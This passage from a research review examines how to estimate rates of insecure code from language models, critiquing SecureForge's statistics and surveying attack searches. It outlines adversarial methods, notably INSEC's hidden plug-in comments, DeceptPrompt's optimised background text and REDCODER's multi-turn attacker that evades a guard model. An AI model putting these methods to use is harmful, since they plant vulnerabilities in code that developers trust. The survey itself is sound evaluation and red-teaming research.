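In the example, the average is 0.495 / 0.01 + 0.505 / 0.50 ≈ 50.5, so the formula gives 1 / 50.5 ≈ 0.0198, which is the correct rate. The formula assumes that every request can fail. A chain never visits prompts that cannot fail, so if half of all requests were completely safe, the formula would give twice the true rate.

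The larger problem is that the average depends mostly on prompts the chain hardly ever visits. Take three made-up kinds of request, with an overall failure rate of 1.1%:

| Share of requests | Failure probability | Share of the chain | Share of the average of 1 / p_fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 90% |
| 8% | 1% | 7.3% | 8% |
| 2% | 50% | 91.8% | 2% |

Even 32 independent draws from the failure distribution have a 77% chance of missing the first kind, and the estimate is then about 11%, ten times too high. If exactly one draw is of the first kind, the estimate falls to about 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate, so a single draw can change the estimate by a factor of about 35. Statisticians call this a harmonic mean estimator and generally avoid it for this reason.

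SecureForge's chains have two further problems. With the uniform prior assumed earlier, the estimates of p_fail cannot fall below 0.125, so the formula would give a failure rate of at least 12.5% even for a model that never wrote unsafe code. The acceptance rule also leaves out p_user, so the result would describe the tasks that the rewriting model tends to produce. A developer with a representative log of requests would not need the chain and could count the unsafe programs directly.

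### What SecureForge's 23% and 12.7% measure

The main rates in SecureForge come from the 250 held-out prompts, not the chains. Einstein and colleagues planned ten rollouts per prompt, or 2,500 programs per model. They compared a plain request for code with two more careful instructions. One asked for production code, for instance with debugging traces turned off, and the other added information about the weakness under test. Frontier models wrote unsafe code 23% of the time on average when the instructions asked for secure code and listed the weaknesses to avoid.

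That makes the result more worrying than the same rate from a casual request. But each prompt had already led to at least one flagged answer, and this selection can raise the average failure rate considerably. Suppose that 80% of the candidate prompts fail 1% of the time and 20% fail 32% of the time, for an average failure rate of 7.2%. Keeping only the prompts that fail at least once in ten rollouts removes most of the first group and almost none of the second, which raises the average to 23%. The size of the effect in SecureForge depends on the failure rates of the rejected candidates, which the paper does not give.

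The estimated failure rate may also depend on the method of estimation. If Einstein and colleagues averaged Beta estimates with a uniform prior and ten rollouts per prompt, an average of 23% would mean that only 17.6% of the programs were unsafe. The paper's credible intervals account for the limited number of rollouts but not for the effect of selecting the prompts.

The 12.7% figure is the share of all programs that were unsafe but passed their tests. If a developer discards every program that fails its tests, the unsafe share of the remaining programs is higher. For example, if 70% of programs passed, about 18% of those would be unsafe. Einstein and colleagues report separately that more than 13% of test-passing programs were still unsafe when the instructions mentioned the weaknesses.

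These figures are for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models from early 2026 or before. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 13% of answers from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol worked but were insecure. They used different tasks and a different detector, so their figure is not directly comparable with these.

### SWE-chat: code from real sessions

The 203 more realistic tasks in SecureForge come from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The collection contains sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The programmers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records such sessions, and had published the records with their code on GitHub.

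Einstein and colleagues selected tasks that involved Python and ran Semgrep on the affected files before and after each change:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks that introduced at least one finding | 22 of 203 (11%) |
| New findings in those tasks | 53 |
| Tasks that removed at least one finding | 4 of 203 (2%) |
| Findings removed in those tasks | 21 |
| Tasks with no findings before or after | 146 of 203 (72%) |

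The 11% is a share of tasks, although one sentence in the paper describes it as a share of vulnerabilities. With only 203 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 16%. The tasks were not chosen for having failed, so the 11% is better evidence about ordinary use than the 23%. The two rates still measure different things, because a task in SWE-chat can take several exchanges and change many files, and the finished code may include lines the programmer wrote. In SecureForge's main experiment, a model writes one file in one attempt.

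Einstein and colleagues used the first release of the data, from April 2026, with 205 repositories. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep on each commit, which is a saved set of changes, and counted the findings that were new in the files it modified:

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
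|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Programmer and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 | 0.08 |

At the highest rate, a 200-line change would contain a new finding at most about 9% of the time. The difference between the rows does not show that agents write worse code for the same task, because programmers may leave different kinds of work entirely to an agent. A third of all new findings come from one rule, which flags automated build files that refer to other people's code by a label that its owner can later point at different code. SecureForge's single Python files would never trigger this rule.

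The sample also covers only early adopters with public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a programmer abandons an agent's work completely, the tool does not save the session. Programmers also discard or rewrite a large share of what agents produce, so the findings describe the code that people kept. A company that wanted to know how often its model writes unsafe code would have to check the model's code before users edited it.

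### How far plain sampling goes

Sampling requests at random is good enough for estimating failure rates of 10% or 20%. If the true rate is 10%, 900 independent trials give an estimate with a standard error of one percentage point. More elaborate methods become useful when failures are rare, for example when a developer wants to know how often ordinary requests lead to one especially severe weakness.

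Suppose that a model writes safe code in all of n trials. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Running 30,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate would take about a million trials.

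Rare failures matter because models receive so many requests. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to explain why a small test can miss failures that will occur in use.

For unsafe code, false alarms become a serious obstacle before the number of trials does. If one program in 10,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches every unsafe program but wrongly flags one safe program in 1,000, about 91% of its flags will be false. Better sampling cannot correct this. Semgrep's false-alarm rate was about 31% in Firouzi and Ghafari's manual check. Estimating the rate of rare failures would therefore require a much more precise detector, such as a security test or a confirmed attack for one specific weakness.

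### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution q(x) in which failures are more common than among users' requests, then corrects for the difference. Let yᵢ be 1 if the rollout for prompt xᵢ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The estimate from n prompts is

P(F) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p_user(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · yᵢ

The ratio in brackets is the weight. A prompt that the search draws 100 times as often as users send it gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average if q gives a nonzero probability to every prompt that users might send and that can fail.

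Suppose only one request in 10,000 can lead to a certain weakness, and such requests do so half the time. The true failure rate is 0.00005, and measuring it to within 10% (one standard error) by plain sampling would take about two million trials. If half the trials use the risky kind of request, each of those trials gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About a quarter of all trials then fail, and 300 trials give the same precision.

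The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the other requests also fail once in 20,000 times, the true rate is twice as high, but the 150 trials of them have less than a 1% chance of producing a failure. If one does fail, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to more than 60 times the true rate. The estimate can therefore look stable for a long time while being wrong.

Nobody can reweight SecureForge's prompts in this way, because both parts of the weight are unknown. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if its users can calculate these weights.

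### An early test on small language models

Wu and Hilton, working with the Alignment Research Center, defined the inputs themselves, so they didn't need to know what users would type. In one of their eight input distributions, they drew each token independently according to its frequency in Python code and ended the text with a colon. They then asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

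The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any current coding model. Each combination of model and input distribution had up to 256 target tokens, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These probabilities came from running the model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536, so plain sampling would usually have missed a given target token entirely.

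One of the methods used Metropolis–Hastings to draw inputs x from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x) / T)

Here p(x) is the probability of the input under the chosen distribution, M(x) is the model's raw score for the target token, and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. At each step, the method picks a position in the text and proposes a replacement token using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the score. The rule for accepting the replacement takes into account the probabilities of proposing that edit and its reverse. After the burn-in period, the method weights each input that produces the target token by p(x) / q(x).

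A second importance sampling method also used gradients but chose each token independently. A third method, activation extrapolation, split the model's internal activations into two parts, combined parts from different inputs as if the parts were independent, and counted how many combinations would produce the target token. It did not search for failing inputs.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
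|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

*Average loss over eight input distributions; lower is better.*

Metropolis–Hastings did best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a method that treats tokens independently cannot capture. The errors were still large. A single estimate would receive a loss of 1.48 if it were about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. The scores also include a correction fitted using other tokens' true probabilities, which would not be available in practice.

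In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise this correction and propose a loss that can score an estimate of zero without it. They point out that importance sampling over inputs often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no input that produces them.

The experiment differs greatly from measuring how often a model writes unsafe code. It covers a single output token at temperature 0, whereas a security flaw can take many forms in a program of several hundred tokens. Its inputs are strings of independent tokens, not sentences. It also needs gradients, which companies do not usually provide for models behind an API. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the event "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs. That would define the event precisely, but it would not provide gradients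 or a realistic distribution of requests.

### Rare failures of a single prompt

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They keep the prompt x fixed and estimate p_fail(x), which they call query risk. To make failures more common, they add a vector to the model's activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, then sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

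When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. But when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. With the altered model, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of a slightly different one.

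The method could improve SecureForge's least reliable estimates, which are those for prompts that seldom fail. It requires access to the model's internals, so it would work for an open model such as Qwen but not for GPT-5.4 through an API. Long programs may also be a problem, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. That helps if the beginning of an answer determines whether it is harmful, but a program's only flaw may be an unsafe key length near the end.

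### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use an adaptive version that chooses the stages as it goes. It needs an input model, which gives the probability of each input, and a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failing and reaches zero at failure. A typical run has four steps:

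1. **Sample** 10,000 inputs from the input model and score them.
2. **Set a threshold** that the best-scoring 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. **Copy** the remaining inputs until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy with Metropolis–Hastings steps that stay above the threshold.
4. **Repeat** from the scoring until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold:

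P(s(x) ≥ 0) = Πₖ P(s(x) ≥ Lₖ | s(x) ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds. If 10% of the inputs pass each of four thresholds and 30% of the last set fail, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 0.00003.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, usually in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion samples and about three minutes per property. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on image classifiers with up to about two million parameters, where failures were common enough to compare the two.

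For code, the main difficulty is choosing a score, because Semgrep detects whether a pattern is present but doesn't measure how close a safe program came to containing it. The search could use p_fail(x) as the score and look for prompts above 10%, then 30%, then 50%. But this would estimate the share of requests that fail more than half the time, not P(F), and some prompts would pass a threshold only because noise made their estimates too high. The Metropolis–Hastings steps also need p_user to keep the sample representative.

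Parulekar and Liu later applied the same idea to the model's activations instead of its inputs, which avoids many of the zero estimates. On small models, their method often beat activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but not when underestimates counted much more. The method's accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations.

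*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. All the text comes from the original model, so the method doesn't need an altered version. Applying it to code would require a way to judge how risky a half-written program is.

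### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they tested. They measure the failure probability of each test prompt, rank the prompts, and study how quickly the highest values rise as the set grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, suggests a simple relationship for many distributions. If p(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then

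log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b, where ψ(n) = −log(−log p(n))

They fit a and b to the ten highest values and extend the line, so −log p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. If one prompt in 100 fails at least 1% of the time and one in 1,000 fails at least 5% of the time, the forecast is that one in 10,000 fails at least 14% of the time and one in 100,000 at least 28%.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

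In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific answer directly. Unsafe code can take too many forms for that, so a smaller experiment is more relevant here. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 75% of cases the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

SecureForge's data would not suit such a forecast. The test prompts must be random draws from the same distribution as the later requests, but a chain oversamples prompts that fail. The estimates are also too coarse for the highest failure rates. With a uniform prior, every prompt whose rollouts are all unsafe gets an estimate of 0.875, so the ten worst could easily have identical scores, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

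Forecasting the worst prompt would also add little when some ordinary-looking prompts already fail most of the time. It would be more useful for a severe weakness that no prompt in a small test produces often. The same fitted line can then help estimate the chance of at least one failure among n requests, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − p_fail(xᵢ))

A developer's chance of receiving unsafe code can be high even if no single prompt fails often. A developer who sends 50 requests that each fail 2% of the time has a 64% chance of receiving at least one unsafe program.

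Angell and colleagues combine their estimates for single prompts with extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecasting method during training to make an agent's worst failures in a large set of tasks easier to predict from a small set. This could make forecasts more reliable, but the failure rate may still be high.

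### A model of what users type

The experiments with these methods measured rare tokens, classification errors, harmful answers and similar behaviour, not security flaws in generated code. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes the field as still in its infancy. To apply any of the methods to P(F), researchers would need either a representative sample of requests or a model of how likely each request is. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes another form of splitting, likewise points out that automated attacks on chatbots show that success is possible, but not how likely it is among realistic users.

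ASTPrompter (2025), by Hardy, Liu and colleagues, is an attempt to make red-teaming favour likely prompts. It trains a language model to write prompts that lead to unsafe output and also have low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it. Strings of random characters have high perplexity, and ordinary sentences have low perplexity. Three of ASTPrompter's authors also worked on SecureForge, and Einstein and colleagues say that they build on its insights.

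Requiring low perplexity is a reasonable way to exclude gibberish, but perplexity is a weak guide to how often people will send a prompt. A request for a program that manages a falconry club's bookings can be as fluent as a request for a login page, yet far fewer people will send it. Perplexity is also averaged per token, so a long, very specific request can score as well as a short, common one.

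Records of real use provide more direct evidence, and the prompts in them differ considerably from SecureForge's. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues classify only 12% of prompts as requests to create new code, compared with 18% that ask for an explanation of existing code or behaviour. Many prompts make sense only in context, such as "yes please" after an agent has proposed a change, so a model of isolated prompts would miss much of what determines the final code. To obtain tasks that a model could attempt in one step, Einstein and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 combine the user's messages into a single request, then checked the results by hand.

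A practical alternative is to estimate the frequency of broad types of request instead of exact prompts. If sₖ is the share of requests of type k and rₖ is the rate of unsafe code for that type, then

P(F) = Σₖ sₖ · rₖ

If 5% of requests involve database queries and 10% of the resulting programs are unsafe, database queries add 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Usage records can show what share of requests each type makes up. The failure rate for each type has to come from randomly chosen requests of that type, because prompts that a search kept for failing would make the rate too high. The search can still show which types need more samples, especially those that are rare in the records but fail often.

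## Other automated searches for prompts that yield unsafe code

SecureForge's search is roughly a sampler. It spreads its effort over many prompts that yield unsafe code, in proportion to how often each one does. An optimiser looks for the one prompt that yields unsafe code most often. Researchers have also used optimisers, as well as simpler methods that generate many prompts and keep the ones that yield unsafe code. Some of these searches use prompts like those of ordinary developers and others use prompts like those of attackers, so their success rates measure different things.

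### Samplers and optimisers

In the earlier example of three prompts that fail 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the chain spends 60% of its time on the worst one. An optimiser would return only that prompt, which is right for someone who wants to know how bad the worst case is. But if that prompt only triggers false alarms, the optimiser has found nothing, while the chain has still spent 40% of its time on the other two.

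An optimiser can keep a large pool of candidates and still lose variety. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers harmful text, not code, notes that selecting on a single score can improve results by repeatedly exploiting one lineage, so that all the surviving prompts are variations on the same ancestor. The paper's remedy is to choose parents from several groups of related prompts.

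Optimisers also tend to overstate how often their best prompt fails. If 100 prompts each fail 20% of the time and each is given ten rollouts, there is a 96% chance that at least one will produce five or more unsafe programs. An optimiser would select that prompt, with a measured failure rate of at least 50%. As with SecureForge's estimates, new rollouts would correct this.

### Reconstructing prompts from flawed code

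*CodeLMSec Benchmark* (Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first automated method for finding prompts that yield unsafe code when only a model's answers are available. Each prompt is the opening of a program, with imports, a function header and a comment that describes the function, which a model would normally complete. To generate new prompts, Hajipour and colleagues showed the model three examples in which the unsafe part of a program came before its opening. They then gave it a fourth unsafe part, and the model wrote an opening to match.

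The same model completed each new opening several times, and CodeQL checked the completions. CodeQL's findings did not influence later prompts, so the method samples openings the model is likely to generate, whether or not they often lead to unsafe code, and sorts them afterwards.

For each weakness, Hajipour and colleagues used five orderings of the examples, five new openings per ordering and five completions per opening, which gives 125 programs. Across ten weaknesses in Python, ChatGPT wrote 501 unsafe programs from the new openings, but only 47 from the same number of attempts at completing the openings of the original examples. CodeGen, a small open model, wrote 124 and 59. Some of the difference may come from the removal of duplicates before counting, because a handful of prompts will produce more identical programs than a large set.

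Including the unsafe code in the examples added little to ChatGPT's total, which was still 484 when the examples contained only openings. It made more difference for some weaknesses, such as code injection (CWE-94), for which ChatGPT wrote 35 unsafe programs with the code in the examples and 8 without it.

Hajipour and colleagues then tested whether prompts that had made one model fail would also work on the other:

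| Model that wrote the prompts | Unsafe Python programs from ChatGPT | Unsafe Python programs from CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 34% |
| CodeGen | 40% | 30% |

The 81% and 30% figures are too high as general failure rates, because each prompt had already produced unsafe code from the model that wrote it. The other two figures don't have this problem, and they show that prompts that produce unsafe code from one model often do so from another, but at a very different rate.

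The method also produced a fixed benchmark of 280 prompts, 200 for Python and 80 for C. GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B wrote candidate prompts, and a prompt qualified if it led GPT-4 to write unsafe code at least once. In 2023, the top-ranked answers of five models were unsafe for 54% to 76% of the Python prompts. Models from 2025 did better on the benchmark. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that 57.8% of the code from DeepSeek's R1 was secure, compared with 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

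These scores measure only security. Santos de Moura and colleagues list CodeLMSec among the early benchmarks that rely on static analysis and do not check whether the code works. This may explain why CodeGen wrote the fewest unsafe programs of the five models in 2023, even though it solved only 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 73% for ChatGPT.

SecureForge's seed stage also works back from flawed code to a request. Tessa and colleagues do the same, having a model write the request in the voice of a student. But their instructions allow the request to ask openly for the unsafe behaviour, so the prompt is not always benign.

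### Optimising text added to a request

Other researchers search for text to add to the request rather than rewording it. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, INSEC, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*. In their scenario, an attacker controls software between the programmer and the model, such as an editor plug-in. The plug-in adds the same short comment to every completion request, and the programmer never sees it.

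To find a comment that makes a particular weakness more common, the search needs only the model's completions and CodeQL's verdicts on them. In outline, it has four steps:

1. **Start** with a pool of 20 short strings, some random and some derived from the differences between safe and unsafe solutions.
2. **Change** randomly chosen tokens in each string.
3. **Test** the old and new strings on a few coding tasks, and keep the 20 that lead to unsafe code most often.
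4. **Repeat** until the results stop improving, then choose the best string on a separate set of tasks.

The size of the pool determines how greedy this optimiser is. Jenko and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 160 with the same compute. Very small pools gave weak results because the search committed too early, and very large pools did so because each string received too few rounds of improvement.

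The experiments covered 16 weaknesses in five programming languages. The best comments raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's share of unsafe completions from 22% to 73%. Increases of about 50 percentage points were typical of the systems tested, which included GitHub Copilot. Comments optimised on two small open models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, raising its share to 55% and 59%. These systems are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

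CodeQL was much more reliable here than in Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, because each task had one known weakness and Jenko and colleagues chose the query to match it. A manual check put CodeQL's accuracy at 98%. The evidence that the code still worked is weaker. They tested whether code worked on ordinary programming problems, where the comment did little or no harm to the strongest systems. This shows that a programmer would probably not notice the attack in everyday use, but not that the unsafe completions worked.

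Most of the final comments mix words, code and symbols from several alphabets and are hard for people to interpret. Jenko and colleagues did not publish the comments, and they told the models' developers about the attack 45 days before releasing the paper.

*DeceptPrompt* (Wu, Liu and Xiao, 2023) searches for added text that reads like normal English. The text gives harmless background to the request and never mentions security. The search needs more access to the model than INSEC does, because it uses the probabilities the model gives to each token.

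Before the search, a model writes safe code for the request, and the researchers edit a flaw into it by hand. The search then looks for background text that makes this unsafe program as probable as possible. It minimises a loss with two parts:

L = α · L_function + β · L_flaw

L_flaw rises as the model assigns lower probability to the few tokens that make the program unsafe, and L_function does the same for the rest of the program. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the texts with the lowest loss, swaps sentences between other texts, replaces words with synonyms and occasionally has ChatGPT rephrase a text.

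A loss of this kind could supply the score that multilevel splitting needs, which Semgrep does not provide. But the loss is defined for one particular program, and a model can make the same mistake in many other ways.

Wu and colleagues tested four open models on 40 tasks. They counted a task as a success if at least one of five rollouts worked and contained the chosen flaw:

| Model | Request alone | With optimised text |
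|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0% | 62.5% |
| StarChat-15B | 10% | 40% |
| WizardCoder-15B | 10% | 42.5% |
| WizardCoder-3B | 22.5% | 50% |

The abstract gives the average improvement as 50%, but the table implies 38 percentage points. The larger number may come from the average success rate with the added text, which is 49%. CodeLlama's starting figure of zero is expected, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks for which it had written safe code.

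A success rate over five rollouts can make a modest change in p_fail look large. A prompt that fails 13% of the time produces at least one unsafe program in five about half the time. The main comparison is also between prompts with the optimised text and prompts with no added text. A better control would add ten unoptimised sentences of background, since Sternfeld and colleagues later found that even random typing errors can change whether code is safe.

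### Learning from attacker–defender play

In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek unsafe code through conversations of up to five messages, where each message can respond to the target model's last answer. To produce the training data, GPT-4o tried to get unsafe code from Llama-3-8B while a guard model blocked suspicious exchanges. Amazon CodeGuru, a static analyser, checked whether each attempt had succeeded, and GPT-4o received the result before trying again.

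Mo and colleagues used the resulting 2,098 successful conversations to fine-tune a smaller attacker. They also had a language model compare failed attempts with the successes that followed and write notes on what had changed. During a new conversation, the attacker needs only the target's answers, and it looks up the note that best fits the latest exchange.

All 170 test tasks call for unsafe code, some by naming the weakness and others by describing only the unsafe step. REDCODER therefore measures how well models resist a user who wants unsafe code, whereas SecureForge measures whether models write it for users who don't want it.

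Mo and colleagues compared their attacker with direct requests and with four methods developed for other kinds of harmful output. The last column below, calculated from their direct-request rates, gives the highest success rate that five independent direct requests per task could reach, 1 − (1 − r)⁵, where r is the success rate for one request.

| Target model | One direct request | Best of the four other methods | REDCODER | Five direct requests, at most |
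|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9% | 4% | 39% | 39% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 24% | 12% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 33% | 65% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9% | 22% | 40% | 39% |

REDCODER succeeds if any answer in the conversation contains flagged code, so it has up to five chances. Qwen is the only model for which its success rate is clearly above the maximum that repetition alone could produce. The rate for five direct requests would probably be below that maximum, because some tasks yield flagged code far more often than others. Mo and colleagues do not report that rate, so the comparison does not show how much the attacker gains from steering the conversation.

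The other methods' poor results are easier to interpret. Two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, search for text that makes a model begin its answer by agreeing to help, but a model can agree and then write safe code. Mo and colleagues conclude that code needs its own search methods, although GCG more than doubled the rate at which two of the four models wrote flagged code.

REDCODER's attacker is not updated after training. *RED-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues to update the model that writes the prompts as the search runs. With 120 attempts per target, this raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, though on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), not on code. Such updates would be hard to combine with Markov chain Monte Carlo, because the proposal rule would keep changing and detailed balance would no longer guarantee that prompts are sampled in the right proportions.

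*Peer Pressure* (2026) extends attacker–defender play to populations of attackers and defenders that evolve together. An attacker receives a development task, a type of weakness to aim for, and part of a real program as it was before a security fix. The method confirms successes by running code, which avoids some of a static analyser's false alarms.

### COMET and Amazon's 2025 tournament

Amazon funded the work on REDCODER through a competition between university teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the coding model that the company built for the contest and the annotated data it gave the teams. According to an Amazon announcement quoted by UC Santa Barbara, some teams built programs to attack coding assistants over several messages, and others defended an assistant based on Amazon's 8-billion-parameter model. CodeGuru and human experts judged the results, and the scores accounted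 for the variety of the attacks.

A team from the University of Texas at Dallas entered a system called COMET, which Xu, Li and colleagues describe in *COMET* as a closed loop. One part writes requests from scratch or by altering ordinary coding tasks. Several commercial models then rate the requests, and the system sends the most promising ones to the defenders. Its planner uses the outcomes to decide which kinds of request to try next. For testing between rounds, the team trained a copy of CodeLlama-7B to imitate the defenders but had too little data to do this well.

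In the third tournament, COMET succeeded in 8.5% to 17.5% of its attempts against the four defending teams. Requests that looked like normal engineering work succeeded most often. The success rates count both malicious software and ordinary code with security flaws, so they can't show how often a developer with an honest request would receive unsafe code.

### Searching by type of request

The winning attack system, Purdue University's *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to SecureForge's approach. It describes a coding request by several features, such as the type of bug it could lead to, the kind of program and the language features involved. One combination might be SQL injection, a web server and a variable with two names. Each feature belongs to a tree of broader categories, so a result for one request also gives some information about similar ones.

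ASTRA first samples combinations uniformly and has a panel of language models, defensive systems and static analysers judge them. It looks for boundary cases, where the panel disagrees or can't decide. It then sends some of these cases to the target model and updates its estimates of how likely each case, and each broader category, is to lead to unsafe code. Later requests come from the categories with the highest estimates.

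The search therefore starts by sampling and gradually shifts towards optimising. Its success rate at eliciting unsafe code was above 50% against systems with added defences. The conference version of *ASTRA* reports a 70.5% success rate across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 11% to 66% more problems found than with existing techniques.

In one boundary case, CodeGuru flags a program that a language model classifies as safe. The Purdue team believes the model missed a real flaw here, but in other cases the analyser will have raised a false alarm. A search that favours disputed cases will collect both real flaws and false alarms, so its results need more manual checking than those of a search that ignores disagreement.

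In 2026, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, in *RiskyPy*, built a search that also starts from types of task. It produced the RiskyPy tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used to test static analysis as a guide for code generation. The researchers listed 12 areas of programming in which flaws are common, such as database access and file handling. Taking one, two or three areas at a time gives 298 combinations. For each combination, a DeepSeek model wrote a realistic task that did not mention security, and the task then had to pass three checks:

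- **Quality:** the task is realistic and does not dictate a safe or unsafe way of solving it.
- **Function:** a small model, Ministral 3B, can write a working program for it.
- **Weakness:** Bandit or Semgrep flags the program that GPT-4o-mini writes for it.

If a task failed a check, DeepSeek rewrote it to try to pass that check, up to three times in a row. After near-duplicates were removed, 101 tasks remained. Only four had needed a rewrite to make unsafe code more likely. For the other 97, choosing a risky area of programming was enough, at least as measured by the two analysers.

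Chenail-Larcher and colleagues also ran the procedure with plain rephrasing in place of the targeted rewrites. This version kept 61 tasks at $0.07 each, compared with $0.05 each for targeted rewriting. Targeted rewriting's advantage came almost entirely from the quality and function checks, so it only superficially resembles SecureForge's advantage over repeated rephrasing. At the weakness check, targeted rewriting rescued 4 of 28 tasks and plain rephrasing 0 of 10, which is too small a difference to mean much.

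On the finished tasks, 55% of Qwen3-4B's programs and 70% of Seed-Coder-8B's worked and had at least one Bandit finding. Among all programs, working or not, Bandit flagged 90% of Qwen3-4B's and 95% of Seed-Coder-8B's, while Semgrep flagged 67% and 65%. The share flagged therefore depended more on the analyser than on the model.

### What each search varies and whom it imitates

| Search | What it changes | Feedback during the search | Access to the model | Whom it imitates |
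|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureForge | The whole task | Semgrep's verdicts | Answers | A developer |
| CodeLMSec | The opening of a program | None | Answers | A developer |
| INSEC | A hidden comment | CodeQL's verdicts | Answers | An attacker who controls the editor |
| DeceptPrompt | Background text | Probability of one unsafe program | Token probabilities | A user with the worst possible wording |
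| REDCODER | Up to five messages | The model's replies; CodeGuru's verdicts in training | Answers | A user who wants unsafe code |
| COMET | Single requests and conversations | Judged results from earlier attempts | Answers | An attacker |
| ASTRA | The features of a task | Verdicts on the target's answers | Answers and stated reasoning | Mostly a developer |
| RiskyPy | The whole task | Bandit, Semgrep and a check of function | Answers | A developer |

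SecureForge, ASTRA and RiskyPy are the most useful for finding varied failures, because they change the task itself. INSEC produces one comment per weakness and model, and DeceptPrompt produces one optimised text per task, so the variety in their results comes from tasks that people wrote beforehand. CodeLMSec falls in between, since its new openings can describe new functions but stay close to a few examples.

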